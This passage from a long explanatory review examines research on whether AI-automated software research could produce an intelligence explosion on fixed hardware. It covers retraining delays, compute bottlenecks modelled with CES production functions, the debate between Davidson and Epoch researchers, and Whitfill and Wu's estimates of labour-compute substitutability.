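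Eth and Davidson reply that some progress does not need a new model. On particular tasks, individual improvements in prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolding have often raised performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as a roughly hundredfold increase would. These methods can work quickly, but Davidson and colleagues expect them to reach diminishing returns eventually, after which the time needed to train new models would limit progress.

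The other reply is that training runs can get shorter. On the same chips, a one-month run does a third of the computation of a three-month run. To train an equally capable model in the shorter run, a developer needs methods that are three times as efficient, which is about 1.6 doublings of efficiency. Shortening the run therefore uses up more than nine months of progress if efficiency doubles every six months, but about seven weeks if it doubles every month.

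A company that doesn't want to wait can either accept a weaker model, trained with a third of the effective compute, or put three times as many chips on the run. If training normally uses a third of its chips, a one-month run would use all of them, leaving none for artificial researchers or their experiments. The company could do this occasionally, but doing it every month would stop research.

Cutting training runs from three months to one also helps only once, so runs must keep shrinking for progress to keep accelerating. Eth and Davidson show that the total time can stay finite. If the first run takes two months and each one after it takes 75% as long as the last, any number of runs will fit into eight months. At 90%, they fit into 20 months. Shortening a run by a quarter uses up about 0.4 of a doubling in efficiency, which is a small share of the gain if each generation brings several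 doublings but a large share if it brings only one. Eth and Davidson concede that it may be impossible to keep r above 1 while making every run shorter.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, estimates how much retraining would delay acceleration. His central assumption is that, without retraining, software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which the developer uses to halve the length of the training run, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If one doubling would otherwise have been enough, retraining raises the requirement to two, so it slows the most extreme scenarios the most.

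The estimate of six doublings looks too low under the equation that both sides use. The sixth doubling makes later improvements harder to find without adding research labour. If λ = 1 and β = 0.8, the pace of progress doubles after five doublings without retraining, as Davidson says, but after ten with retraining, so acceleration takes twice as long. The true slowdown may be smaller, because many methods that reduce the compute needed to train a model also reduce the compute needed to run it. Davidson's main conclusion, that retraining slows the acceleration but does not stop it if r is above 1, holds either way.

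Davidson also built two spreadsheet models, one with retraining and one without, in which software at first doubles about once a month. The table shows how long the models take to reach infinite capability, which represents an explosion that continues until it reaches a real limit.

| Doublings of software before the pace doubles | r if λ = 1 | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
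|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 1.5 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 2 | 3 months | – | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

If the first training run takes 100 days, the intelligence explosion lasts ten months even with an r of 2, the top of Eth and Davidson's range. Davidson concludes that it is unlikely to take less time unless training runs are already much shorter when full automation arrives, or improvements outside training are large. If automation comes gradually, he expects runs to shrink before full automation, because faster software progress would already have made long runs less attractive. A sudden jump to full automation would leave less time for runs to shrink.

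In the spreadsheet, developers use half the chips to search for better algorithms and the other half to continue training the existing model, so no earlier training is wasted. The delay could be longer if a new algorithm required training from scratch. All of these figures also assume that developers can shorten training by spreading it over enough chips, and Forethought warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if they cannot.

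### Why software would come first

Even with these delays, the software loop is faster than the two that involve chips. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that it would take about a year to make as many chips of a new design as already exist.

They also expect AI to take over software research before chip design or chip production. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can observe their own researchers and generate the data needed to train AI to do it. Chip design requires physical experiments and specialist knowledge that engineers, mostly at other companies, learn through apprenticeship. Making more chips requires robots that can do everything from mining to building factories, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to progress.

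Davidson and colleagues give the software loop, which would start first, about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration alone, compared with about 65% for chip design and about 80% for chip production. Production has the highest figure because it needs little innovation. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, as long as there are enough raw materials. They put the chance at about 75% for software and chip design together, and at about 90% for all three loops. A software explosion could therefore stall, and a slower one could follow once chips became better and more plentiful. In one of their scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, and rapid progress resumes only after the hardware loops have sped up.

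### How sure the authors are

Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software explosion between 30% and 60% if hardware stays fixed and society doesn't intervene. They report this figure only in a footnote because they don't want readers to give it too much weight. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's 50% estimate also leaves out regulation and conflict, and they call their numbers very rough. They describe the companion paper behind the estimate, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), as a rough research note and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions. Davidson gives the same warning in his note on retraining.

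Eth and Davidson expect r to decline as software approaches its limits, so the sooner full automation comes, the more likely r is to still be above 1. However, they see no reason to think that those limits lie just above human ability.

They ask AI companies to measure their software progress and disclose it to trusted outsiders, because the public evidence is patchy. They are least sure about the effect of holding hardware constant, which they call an open question. They suggest investigating it by, for example, checking whether growing hardware made past advances possible, including the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models.

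## April 2025: the objection that experiments need compute

In April 2025, Davidson returned to the question of whether software progress could keep accelerating on fixed hardware, which he and Eth had left open. His Forethought research note, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), examines the objection that experiments need compute, which two researchers at Epoch AI had recently raised. Davidson considers it the best objection to a software explosion.

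The objection is that a larger workforce can use a fixed supply of experiment compute more efficiently, but only up to a limit. Once better planning can save no more compute, adding researchers does not speed up progress. Progress then slows because each improvement takes more experiments than the last, and the chips can run only a limited number.

### A ceiling on the speed of progress

Davidson makes the objection precise with a formula that economists use for production from two inputs, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

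Y = (aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, each measured so that its present level is 1. The weight a measures how much compute matters at present. Starting from present levels, 1% more compute makes progress about a% faster, and 1% more labour makes it about (1−a)% faster. The parameter ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1−ρ), so when ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements.

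Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so Y approaches a^(1/ρ). With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, that limit is 2^5, or 32, which Davidson rounds to "about 30". In that case, no number of AI researchers, however intelligent, could make progress more than 32 times as fast as it is now. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes Y = K^a L^(1−a), which has no ceiling.

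The table shows the pace of progress, as a multiple of the present pace, when compute stays fixed and a is 0.5.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
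| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of ρ for other industries run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100. He treats a as less important than ρ and keeps it at 0.5, but the ceiling is very sensitive to a. At ρ = −0.2, reducing a to 0.3 raises the ceiling from 32 to about 410, and increasing a to 0.7 lowers the ceiling to 6.

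Fixed compute makes an explosion harder even when there is no ceiling. At ρ = 0 and a = 0.5, doubling the workforce speeds up progress by only 41%. If r measures the returns to labour and compute together, acceleration then requires r above 2 instead of 1. In March, Davidson lowered r from 4 to 3 to account for constant experiment compute. If a is 0.5 and compute had been growing at least as fast as the workforce, he should have lowered it to 2 or less, and his remaining corrections would have brought the final estimate to about 0.8 instead of 1.2. His higher figure holds only if a is smaller or experiments need less compute as software improves.

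### Erdil and Barnett's case

Davidson was responding to a passage in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett wrote as researchers at Epoch AI. Erdil had also led the 2024 work on returns to research. The article appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, whose posts give their authors' views and not necessarily the institute's.

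On 17 April, *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) presented a start-up that would produce training environments for automating ordinary work. Six days later, *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that Barnett had already left Epoch and that Erdil planned to stay for about another month.

Erdil and Barnett accepted that a software-only explosion would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. They thought it much more plausible that research also needs data from experiments. Epoch had noted that AI hardware and software improved at similar rates. Erdil and Barnett added that, among the software fields they had studied, AI had the fastest growth in both, at about three- to fourfold a year. They conceded that they could not tell from this how well labour could replace compute.

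Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they looked to other parts of the economy. Oberfield and Raval had estimated in 2014 that σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing was 0.7. Erdil and Barnett wrote that with this value, any software-only singularity would "fizzle out after less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency". Davidson could not tell where the order-of-magnitude figure came from. He converted σ = 0.7 to a ρ of −0.4, which gives a ceiling of about 6. A more precise ρ of −0.43 gives a ceiling of 5.

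A limit of less than tenfold does follow if Y replaces research labour in the law of motion. The calculation assumes that a is 0.5, that labour and compute start in balance, and that labour then grows in proportion to A. As labour outgrows compute, an extra 1% of labour speeds up progress by less, and acceleration ends once software has improved by a factor of (r−1)^(−1/ρ). With σ = 0.7, that factor is 5 when r is 3 and stays below 10 for r up to about 3.7. If r is 2 or less, progress never accelerates. So the claim is right for most published values of r, provided AI research resembles manufacturing and the compute needed per experiment does not fall.

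Erdil and Barnett also pointed out that software libraries, laboratory equipment and, more recently, AI coding tools had automated parts of research without dramatically accelerating science. They took this as evidence that research tasks complement one another. They acknowledged that it is only weak evidence that fixed compute would limit progress. When machines do only some of the tasks, the people doing the rest may limit progress, and full automation would remove that limit.

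*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* is mostly about a different question, whether automating research or automating work in general would produce more economic value. It estimates that research and development accounted for only about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9% annual growth in US labour productivity between 1988 and 2022. The US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so the article predicts that broad automation would produce far more value. In a comment on the linkpost, Barnett clarified that the thesis is that automating research alone would raise economic output by much less than automating labour broadly. Even if this is true, a software explosion could still happen, because research can be a small part of the economy and still transform AI.

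Erdil and Barnett's argument about the order of automation has more bearing on the fixed-hardware scenario. If research is among the last jobs that AI can do, much of the economy will already be automated when the software loop begins, and chip production may be growing quickly. As an illustration, they went through 14 tasks of medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six. But medical scientists handle tissue samples and toxic materials, while AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers, so the example is weak evidence about how soon AI could take over AI research.

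Doubting a software explosion did not commit Barnett or Erdil to expecting slow AI progress overall. In Epoch AI's recorded conversation *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Barnett described Erdil as probably the most conservative forecaster at Epoch and himself as possibly the most aggressive.

### Davidson's seven replies

Davidson gives seven reasons to expect ρ to be closer to zero in AI research than in manufacturing, ordered roughly from least to most important. The first is that the economic estimates suffer from poor data and from other changes that coincide with changes in labour and capital. This is a reason to be less certain about ρ, but not to think its true value is higher.

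Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher. Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that a business with a sudden influx of workers has too few machines to use them well at first, but in time finds methods better suited to its new mix of labour and equipment. In his model, ρ is 0 in the long run. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might complete this adjustment in days or weeks. But they would have to discover the new methods, and learning which experiments they can skip may itself require experiments.

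Davidson adds an extreme example, which he tentatively credits to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Unlimited artificial researchers could work through an experiment's calculations in their heads, replacing compute completely with thought. Davidson doesn't consider this practical. It also fails in principle on a fixed stock of chips, because the researchers run on chips too and would use far more compute than the experiment itself.

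A more serious problem for the economic argument is that it extrapolates far beyond its data. The studies behind the estimates often cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would raise labour by several orders of magnitude. Economists use the CES formula largely because it is mathematically convenient, and nobody has tested it over such a range. This is as much a reason to doubt a ceiling of 32 as a ceiling of 5 or 6, and the true limit could be lower or higher.

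The estimates also measure the effect of hiring more workers, but AI researchers could become more intelligent and think faster as well as grow in number. Davidson cites a survey by the forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who asked eight AI researchers what would happen to AI progress if everyone at their level of the field were as good as a company's top employee instead of its median one. The median guess was that progress would be six times as fast. If that is right, a ceiling of 5.7 is too low, because a team of excellent humans would already exceed it. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. A researcher who chooses experiments twice as well gets as much from each chip as two chips gave before. In the formula, this is equivalent to raising K, and the ceiling rises in proportion to K.

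Davidson next replies that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. The number of experiments then grows as software improves, and so does the number of artificial researchers. If both grow in proportion to A, so does Y, whatever the value of ρ. The ceiling disappears and the threshold for r returns to 1. This is the strongest of the seven replies, since it would defeat the objection without changing the economists' estimates. It works only if experiments on models of a fixed capability remain informative as the best models improve.

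Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves. He asks how much faster algorithms would improve if trillions of superintelligent researchers arrived today and compute stayed the same. They could run smaller experiments, stop the unpromising ones early, optimise every layer of the software and think of much better ideas. A washing-machine factory has few comparable opportunities. After talking to AI researchers, Davidson thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible, which rules out any ρ below about −0.3, and he has some doubt about a ceiling below 30. As he notes, a sceptic can simply disagree, because the argument rests on judgement about a situation nobody has observed.

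His last reply is that developers need only one route to better AI that does not depend on large experiments. They might extrapolate from small experiments, build better scaffolding around finished models, or use AI systems to generate training data for their successors. The CES formula assumes that the scarcest input limits research, whereas Davidson thinks developers could switch to whichever method makes the best use of abundant labour. His argument requires at least one of these methods to keep producing gains for a long time. It is doubtful that scaffolding would, since Davidson and his colleagues had predicted diminishing returns from improvements to finished models.

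Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, slightly below the 0 that he says the March report assumed. He expects compute to have little effect early in an explosion, because he thinks ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 give similar predictions until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But in the table above, the predictions already differ substantially at 1,000 times the labour, where progress is 32 times as fast with ρ = 0 and 10 times as fast with ρ = −0.2. Millions of AI researchers could provide that much labour on the first day of full automation.

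### Labour and compute have already grown apart

Davidson also posted *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* on the forum LessWrong, where it led to a long discussion. The most important comment tested the formula against the history of AI. The commenter estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years since AlexNet, the image-recognition program that began the boom in neural networks, while the number of people working on the most advanced AI had grown by three or four.

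If labour and compute were strong complements, such uneven growth should have made labour the scarce input and extra compute of almost no use. With ρ = −0.4 and the two inputs equally important at the start, an extra 1% of compute would initially speed up progress by 0.5%, but by only about 0.02% after compute had grown 10,000 times as much as labour. A company that divided its research budget accordingly would then spend less than 3% of it on compute. But companies were spending enormous sums on chips, and their researchers wanted more.

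Davidson found this a compelling objection to the simple model, and said that it moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2. Another commenter pointed out that the uneven growth was not enough on its own, because compute had become vastly cheaper relative to researchers. Companies will buy more chips per researcher when chips get cheaper, even if the two are hard to substitute. With σ = 0.7, a thousandfold fall in the relative price would raise the ratio of compute to labour about 125-fold. Strong complementarity does not easily explain why spending on compute has kept up with spending on people despite the fall in price. Whitfill and Wu later used prices and quantities together to estimate σ at AI companies, and two versions of the model gave divergent results.

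The first commenter also questioned the formula's starting point, imagining a world with today's chips and only one AI researcher, Bob, who is as able as a typical employee but thinks ten times more slowly. Someone there could set Bob's output to 1, apply the same formula and conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only a few times faster than Bob. Existing companies already exceed that limit by a wide margin. The formula's ceiling is therefore informative only if there is evidence that labour and compute are roughly in balance at the starting point.

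Davidson replied that in Bob's world nobody would pay for more compute, because Bob could not use the chips he already had. He argued that real AI companies pay high salaries and their researchers also ask for more compute, so neither input is a hard limit, and an a of 0.5 seemed about right to him. A third commenter objected that salaries were not that high, and that part of a famous researcher's value lies in attracting investors. The ceiling depends strongly on a. If a company got the best value from its budget by spending nine times as much on research compute as on researchers, a would be 0.9. At ρ = −0.2, unlimited labour would then make progress only 1.7 times as fast.

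### Near-frontier experiments

The historical argument loses much of its force if the scarce input is something narrower than compute. An algorithm that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so the experiments that matter might be those close in size to the largest training runs. For illustration, Davidson counts an experiment as near-frontier if it uses 1% as much compute as training the largest current model. If a company has total compute C and its largest training run uses F, the number of such experiments it can run is

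N = 100 × C/F

Better algorithms do not increase N. A company with three times the compute of its largest training run can run 300 near-frontier experiments, and it can still run only 300 after its software becomes a thousand times more efficient, though the models in them will be much more capable. A sceptic can therefore accept that experiments at a fixed capability come to need less compute and still maintain that research has a fixed input. To raise N without more chips, the company would have to make its largest training runs smaller.

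Davidson had already given two answers to this version in the note. First, researchers might learn to extrapolate from experiments that use an ever smaller share of the company's compute. Second, he argued that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run had fallen over the previous ten years, because training runs had grown much faster than the total supply of AI compute. If these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it had not.

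A commenter answered that individual companies may have kept up their supply of experiments. A company that moves from $1 million models to $100 million ones can still run 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of its training run, with half as much compute as that run uses. Davidson had the impression that training runs had taken up a growing share of company compute. He thought OpenAI's largest runs used far less than 10% of its compute in 2015 and that this was no longer true, but he was not confident. Even if he is right, steady progress does not prove that large experiments were unimportant, because the number of researchers rose over the same years and their extra work could have made up for a modest fall in N.

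In the discussion, Davidson conceded that this model fits the record much better than the simple one. He guessed that research labour had grown about 100-fold in a decade, but perhaps only tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and lower average quality, while N had stayed the same or fallen slightly. With ρ = −0.4 and a balanced start, a tenfold rise in labour relative to experiments reduces the effect of an extra 1% of labour from 0.5% to about 0.3%. It seemed realistic to him that experiments have become scarcer but hiring still helps. The model also explains why companies keep spending more on chips, because they need more just to keep N constant as their training runs grow.

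A commenter in the discussion posed a harder test for the objection. Suppose a company has all of OpenAI's resources, but its employees are aliens who think ten times more slowly, and the best of them is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. The commenter expected this company to progress perhaps ten times more slowly. By symmetry, a company whose staff think ten times faster than OpenAI's and all match its best researchers should progress perhaps ten times faster. It would be a strange coincidence if better researchers stopped helping at exactly the level humans have reached.

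Davidson thought this was probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier model, though not a decisive one. A sceptic could say that the aliens have more compute than they can use, while humans happen to be near the point where experiments become the limit. As evidence, the sceptic could argue that human researchers want more compute and the aliens would not. Davidson thought the aliens probably would have a use for more, because they could run every test at a larger scale or search through possible designs automatically. He noted that evolution produced intelligence with almost no thought and an enormous number of trials.

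Even if compute were plentiful, waiting times could still limit progress, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones and only so many can run in sequence each day. Davidson sketched a formula in which research effort at first produces nearly proportional gains and then sharply diminishing ones. He did not believe it, because it would imply that other sciences gain almost nothing from expanding beyond a certain size, and he knew of no such case. But he expected waiting times to matter to some extent, and experiments that use less compute do not remove this limit unless they also finish sooner.

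One commenter argued that researchers acquire research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth testing, by working with new experiments, and that it goes out of date as a field advances. If so, an AI system could not become an excellent researcher just by reading everything already written, and the supply of experiments would limit its judgement as well as the number of ideas it could test. Davidson answered that AI systems can learn from every copy's experience. If it takes 1,000 experiments to advance a field by one step, a human expert might take part in ten of them, while an AI system could learn from all 1,000. AI systems would then get more out of each experiment, but this would not increase the number of experiments available.

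### Two forecasts

Davidson's note ends with a 10–40% chance of a software explosion despite compute bottlenecks, an estimate he calls very tentative. He defines an explosion as a rise of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. That is nearly 17 doublings. If software normally doubles every six months, progress would have to average more than eight times its usual pace. With a = 0.5, any ρ below about −0.33 would rule out such an explosion, even if ideas did not get harder to find.

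In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, published on 26 April while he was still at Epoch, Erdil (2025) put the chance of a "software-only singularity" at about 10%. He defined this as a tenfold acceleration of algorithmic progress for at least a few consecutive months in the next decade, with the stock of compute no more than doubling. He argued that AI research needs experiments and data, that automating it would be about as hard as automating remote work in general, and that many important algorithms help only at large scale. He called these arguments "not very strong" and thought an explosion would be about as likely as not if they failed.

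Erdil and Davidson were estimating different things. Erdil's event could be much smaller than Davidson's, since three months at ten times the usual pace brings only about five doublings. But it has to happen within ten years, and Erdil's median estimate was that AI would take about 20 years to automate all remote work. Much of his doubt is therefore about whether AI will be able to do the research in time. Davidson said in the comments that he had mainly been thinking of the period around full automation, so his range leaves out most of that doubt. He was unsure whether he disagreed with Epoch's researchers about the final probability.

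Erdil still expected AI to cause explosive economic growth eventually. He thought this growth would need increasing supplies of compute and data, which a largely automated economy could provide but artificial researchers in a single data centre could not.

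## July 2025: estimating whether labour can replace compute

Davidson and his opponents had used manufacturing figures to argue about σ, the elasticity of substitution, because nobody had estimated it for AI research. In July 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale published the first estimate, based on the records of four AI companies. Labour replaces compute easily in one version of their model and cannot replace it at all in the other.

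### Why it matters whether σ is above 1

Whitfill and Wu start from the usual law of motion and replace research labour with F(K, L), the constant-elasticity formula from Davidson's note, in which K is experiment compute and L is labour:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) F(K, L)^λ

After full automation, L grows with A, as in the simple model, and everything else stays fixed. In the notation used so far, with a as the weight of compute in the formula, growth becomes explosive under these conditions:

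| σ | Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1−a)λ > β | r above 1/(1−a), which is 2 if a is 0.5 |
| Below 1 | β < 0 | Ideas that get easier to find |

When σ is below 1, F has a ceiling, so growth can keep accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one easier. If that were true, a constant team of humans could already cause an explosion, and Whitfill and Wu find it fairly implausible.

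These conditions describe the long run. If σ is just below 1, research can still accelerate very greatly before the ceiling limits it, but if σ is 0 it cannot accelerate at all.

### What prices can reveal

Nobody can observe σ directly, but a company's spending contains a clue. If the company keeps the cost of its research as low as possible, it will use more of whichever input gets cheaper, and the size of its response depends on σ. Whitfill and Wu derive the relationship

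ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/p)

where H is the number of human staff, w is their pay and p is the price of compute. The slope of the line is σ.

Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a researcher's pay and another $1 million on compute for their experiments. Compute then becomes ten times cheaper while pay stays the same.

| σ | Compute per researcher | New spending on compute per researcher |
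|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | $100,000 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | $320,000 |
| 1 | 10 times as much | $1 million |
| 2 | 100 times as much | $10 million |

When compute gets cheaper, a company for which compute and labour are complements keeps most of the saving or spends it on people, since more compute is of little use without them. If they are substitutes, the company buys so much more compute that its total spending on compute rises. The estimate therefore depends on whether AI companies' spending on compute rose or fell relative to pay as compute got cheaper.

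### Four companies and 27 observations

The data run to 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. Those ranges contain 25 company-years, though Whitfill and Wu report 27 observations. Much of the data they needed was not public.

| Quantity | Source | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | PitchBook, a business database | Researchers are a constant share of all staff |
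| Training compute | Epoch's database of notable models, added up by company and year | A company that released no major model used as much as the year before |
| Experiment compute | One third of training compute | The ratio is the same at every company in every year |
| Pay | Financial statements where available, otherwise job advertisements, salary websites and news reports | Salary is 40% of total pay |
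| Price of compute | Cloud rental rates, per unit of computation | Guesses about which chips each company used |

Financial statements cover pay at DeepMind up to 2023 and at OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, which accounts for about half of the observations. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu estimated the pay of a mid-level research scientist. They also assumed that AI did none of the research before 2025.

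The figures for experiment compute are the weakest. They come from a single press report that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $3 billion on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu apply this ratio of one third to four companies over eleven years. But Epoch AI points out that OpenAI had spread the research cost over several years, and estimates that the actual research cost for 2024 was about $2 billion, which would make the ratio two thirds. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates research from training.

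### Two answers

In the baseline version, Whitfill and Wu compare each company with itself over time and find a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, a tenfold fall in the relative price of compute leads a company to use about 380 times as much of it per employee. This standard error assumes the data are accurate, so they also calculate one that allows for their own guesswork. It is about twice as large, at 0.66, but σ is still clearly above 1.

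The second version takes up the argument that only near-frontier experiments are scarce. Whitfill and Wu replace compute in the formula with the number of these experiments a company can run:

E = x × (experiment compute / training compute)

The factor x accounts for researchers extrapolating from smaller tests to the full training run. If they can learn what they need from tests a thousandth the size of the full run, x is 1,000. As long as x stays constant, its value affects neither the estimate of σ nor the conditions for an explosion.

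This version gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for guesswork. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which labour and compute are perfect complements. Whitfill and Wu say that in this case extra labour without extra experiments produces zero growth. But in their equation, software would keep improving at whatever pace the experiments allow, and the extra labour would not speed it up.

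They repeated both estimates with different samples and methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Sample or method | Observations | σ, compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
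| Adjusted compute price | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences on prices | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar throughout. That is right for the second version, but in the baseline the estimate from 2020 onwards is less than one standard error above 1, and the estimate with adjusted prices is below 1.

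### The same history read two ways

In both versions, companies came to spend more on compute relative to pay. One version uses the price of raw compute, which fell sharply, while the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose because the training runs it has to keep up with grew faster than compute prices fell.

A hypothetical company keeps researcher pay constant while compute becomes ten times cheaper. Over the same period, its largest training run grows a thousandfold and its compute per researcher grows a hundredfold, so it spends ten times as much on compute per researcher. In the baseline version, σ is 2 because a tenfold fall in the price of compute led to a hundredfold rise in the quantity used per researcher.

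In the second version, each experiment takes 1,000 times as much compute, and compute is a tenth of the price, so each experiment costs 100 times as much. The company has only 100 times as much compute per researcher, so it runs a tenth as many experiments per researcher. A hundredfold rise in price cut the number of experiments only tenfold, so σ is 0.5. If the company had kept the number of experiments per researcher the same regardless of cost, σ would be 0.

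The result therefore depends on how the size of a useful experiment grows with the frontier. The study's baseline assumes that it doesn't grow, while the second version assumes that it grows in full proportion. Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize), has some evidence for a middle position. He catalogued 36 innovations used in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each one. Among those that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. Erdil and Matthew Barnett had estimated that AI hardware grew three- to fourfold a year. If the largest training runs grew at least that fast, the compute behind a major innovation was shrinking by a third or more each year relative to the frontier, which means that x in the second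 version was rising. The comparison is loose, because the estimates cover the whole development of an innovation rather than a single test.

### The number of experiments never changes in the data

Whitfill and Wu's data could hardly have shown the second version to be wrong, because they set experiment compute at a third of training compute for every company in every year. In their data, the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run therefore never varied. They acknowledge in a footnote that this could make the second estimate "badly wrong".

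Compute per employee in their data is training compute divided by three and then by headcount, so once the regression controls for training compute, only headcount is left to vary. The −0.10 therefore measures how headcount moved with relative prices after allowing for training compute, and contains no information about experiments. The second version seems to fit so well, accounting for 98% of the variation against 86% in the baseline, because most of what it predicts is training compute, which is also one of its predictors.

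When they first posted the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, Whitfill and Wu preferred the second version. They reasoned that if the baseline were right, controlling for training compute should not change the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed completely. They admitted that this reasoning was far from conclusive. The fixed ratio weakens it further, because any error in a company's training compute carries over in full to its experiment compute, so the control could change the estimate even if the baseline were correct. The August paper no longer states a preference and notes that the baseline has relatively better data.

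Later figures suggest that a third was also far too low. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that the runs that produced released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. OpenAI spent more than nine times as much on other things, including experiments, synthetic data and models it never released. At two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs took 12.3% and 22.6%. A commenter on the forum had already calculated that the study's method implied about $30 million of research compute at OpenAI, which was known to have spent at least $1 billion.

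Whitfill replied that an error of constant size would not matter. If true experiment compute is always 30 times the estimate, the line moves up but its slope stays the same. The slope would change if the error varied with prices, however, and this cannot be ruled out with only one snapshot of each company. Davidson had the impression that training runs had taken up a growing share of company compute since 2015. If he is right, companies were running fewer near-frontier experiments as these became more expensive, which suggests a higher σ than the study found.

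### What better algorithms can and cannot do

In the second version, as in Davidson's account, better software does not increase the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. If a new algorithm doubles efficiency, it doubles the effective compute for experiments, but it also doubles the effective compute in the largest training run, so the ratio between them stays the same.

Whitfill suggested that a company could get around this limit by no longer making its best model more capable. Each gain in efficiency would then reduce the compute needed to train a model at that fixed level of capability, so the company could run more full-scale tests. It could build up a very efficient AI workforce this way before training a much more capable model. However, algorithms developed at the original scale might fail at the larger one.

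A commenter pointed out that the study had left out the effect of software on experiments, which nothing cancels in the baseline version. Better algorithms let a chip run more useful experiments, so compute had become cheaper than rental rates suggest. Whitfill agreed, assumed that efficiency doubled every eight months, and found that σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. The August paper gives the same σ using its adjusted compute price.

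That correction seems incomplete. If better algorithms let each chip do twice as much work, the effective price of compute halves and the effective quantity doubles, but Whitfill adjusted only the price. A rough calculation that also adjusts the quantity, using the two published slopes and treating every series as a steady trend, gives a σ of about 1.5. Compute and labour would then still be substitutes, though much weaker ones than in the main estimate.

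The same change also makes σ less important, as Davidson had argued in his note. Whitfill worked through a case with two kinds of efficiency, one for running artificial researchers and one for running experiments. The two can grow at different rates, because experiments mostly involve training models, while artificial researchers mostly involve running them. When σ is below 1, the slower-growing input limits progress, but growth is still explosive if the returns to research are above 1 for both kinds. Whitfill told the commenter that this had changed his mind about when the distinction between complements and substitutes matters. Sceptics then have to base their case against an explosion on the need for near-frontier experiments, or on low returns to making experiments cheaper.

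### Do AI companies minimise costs?

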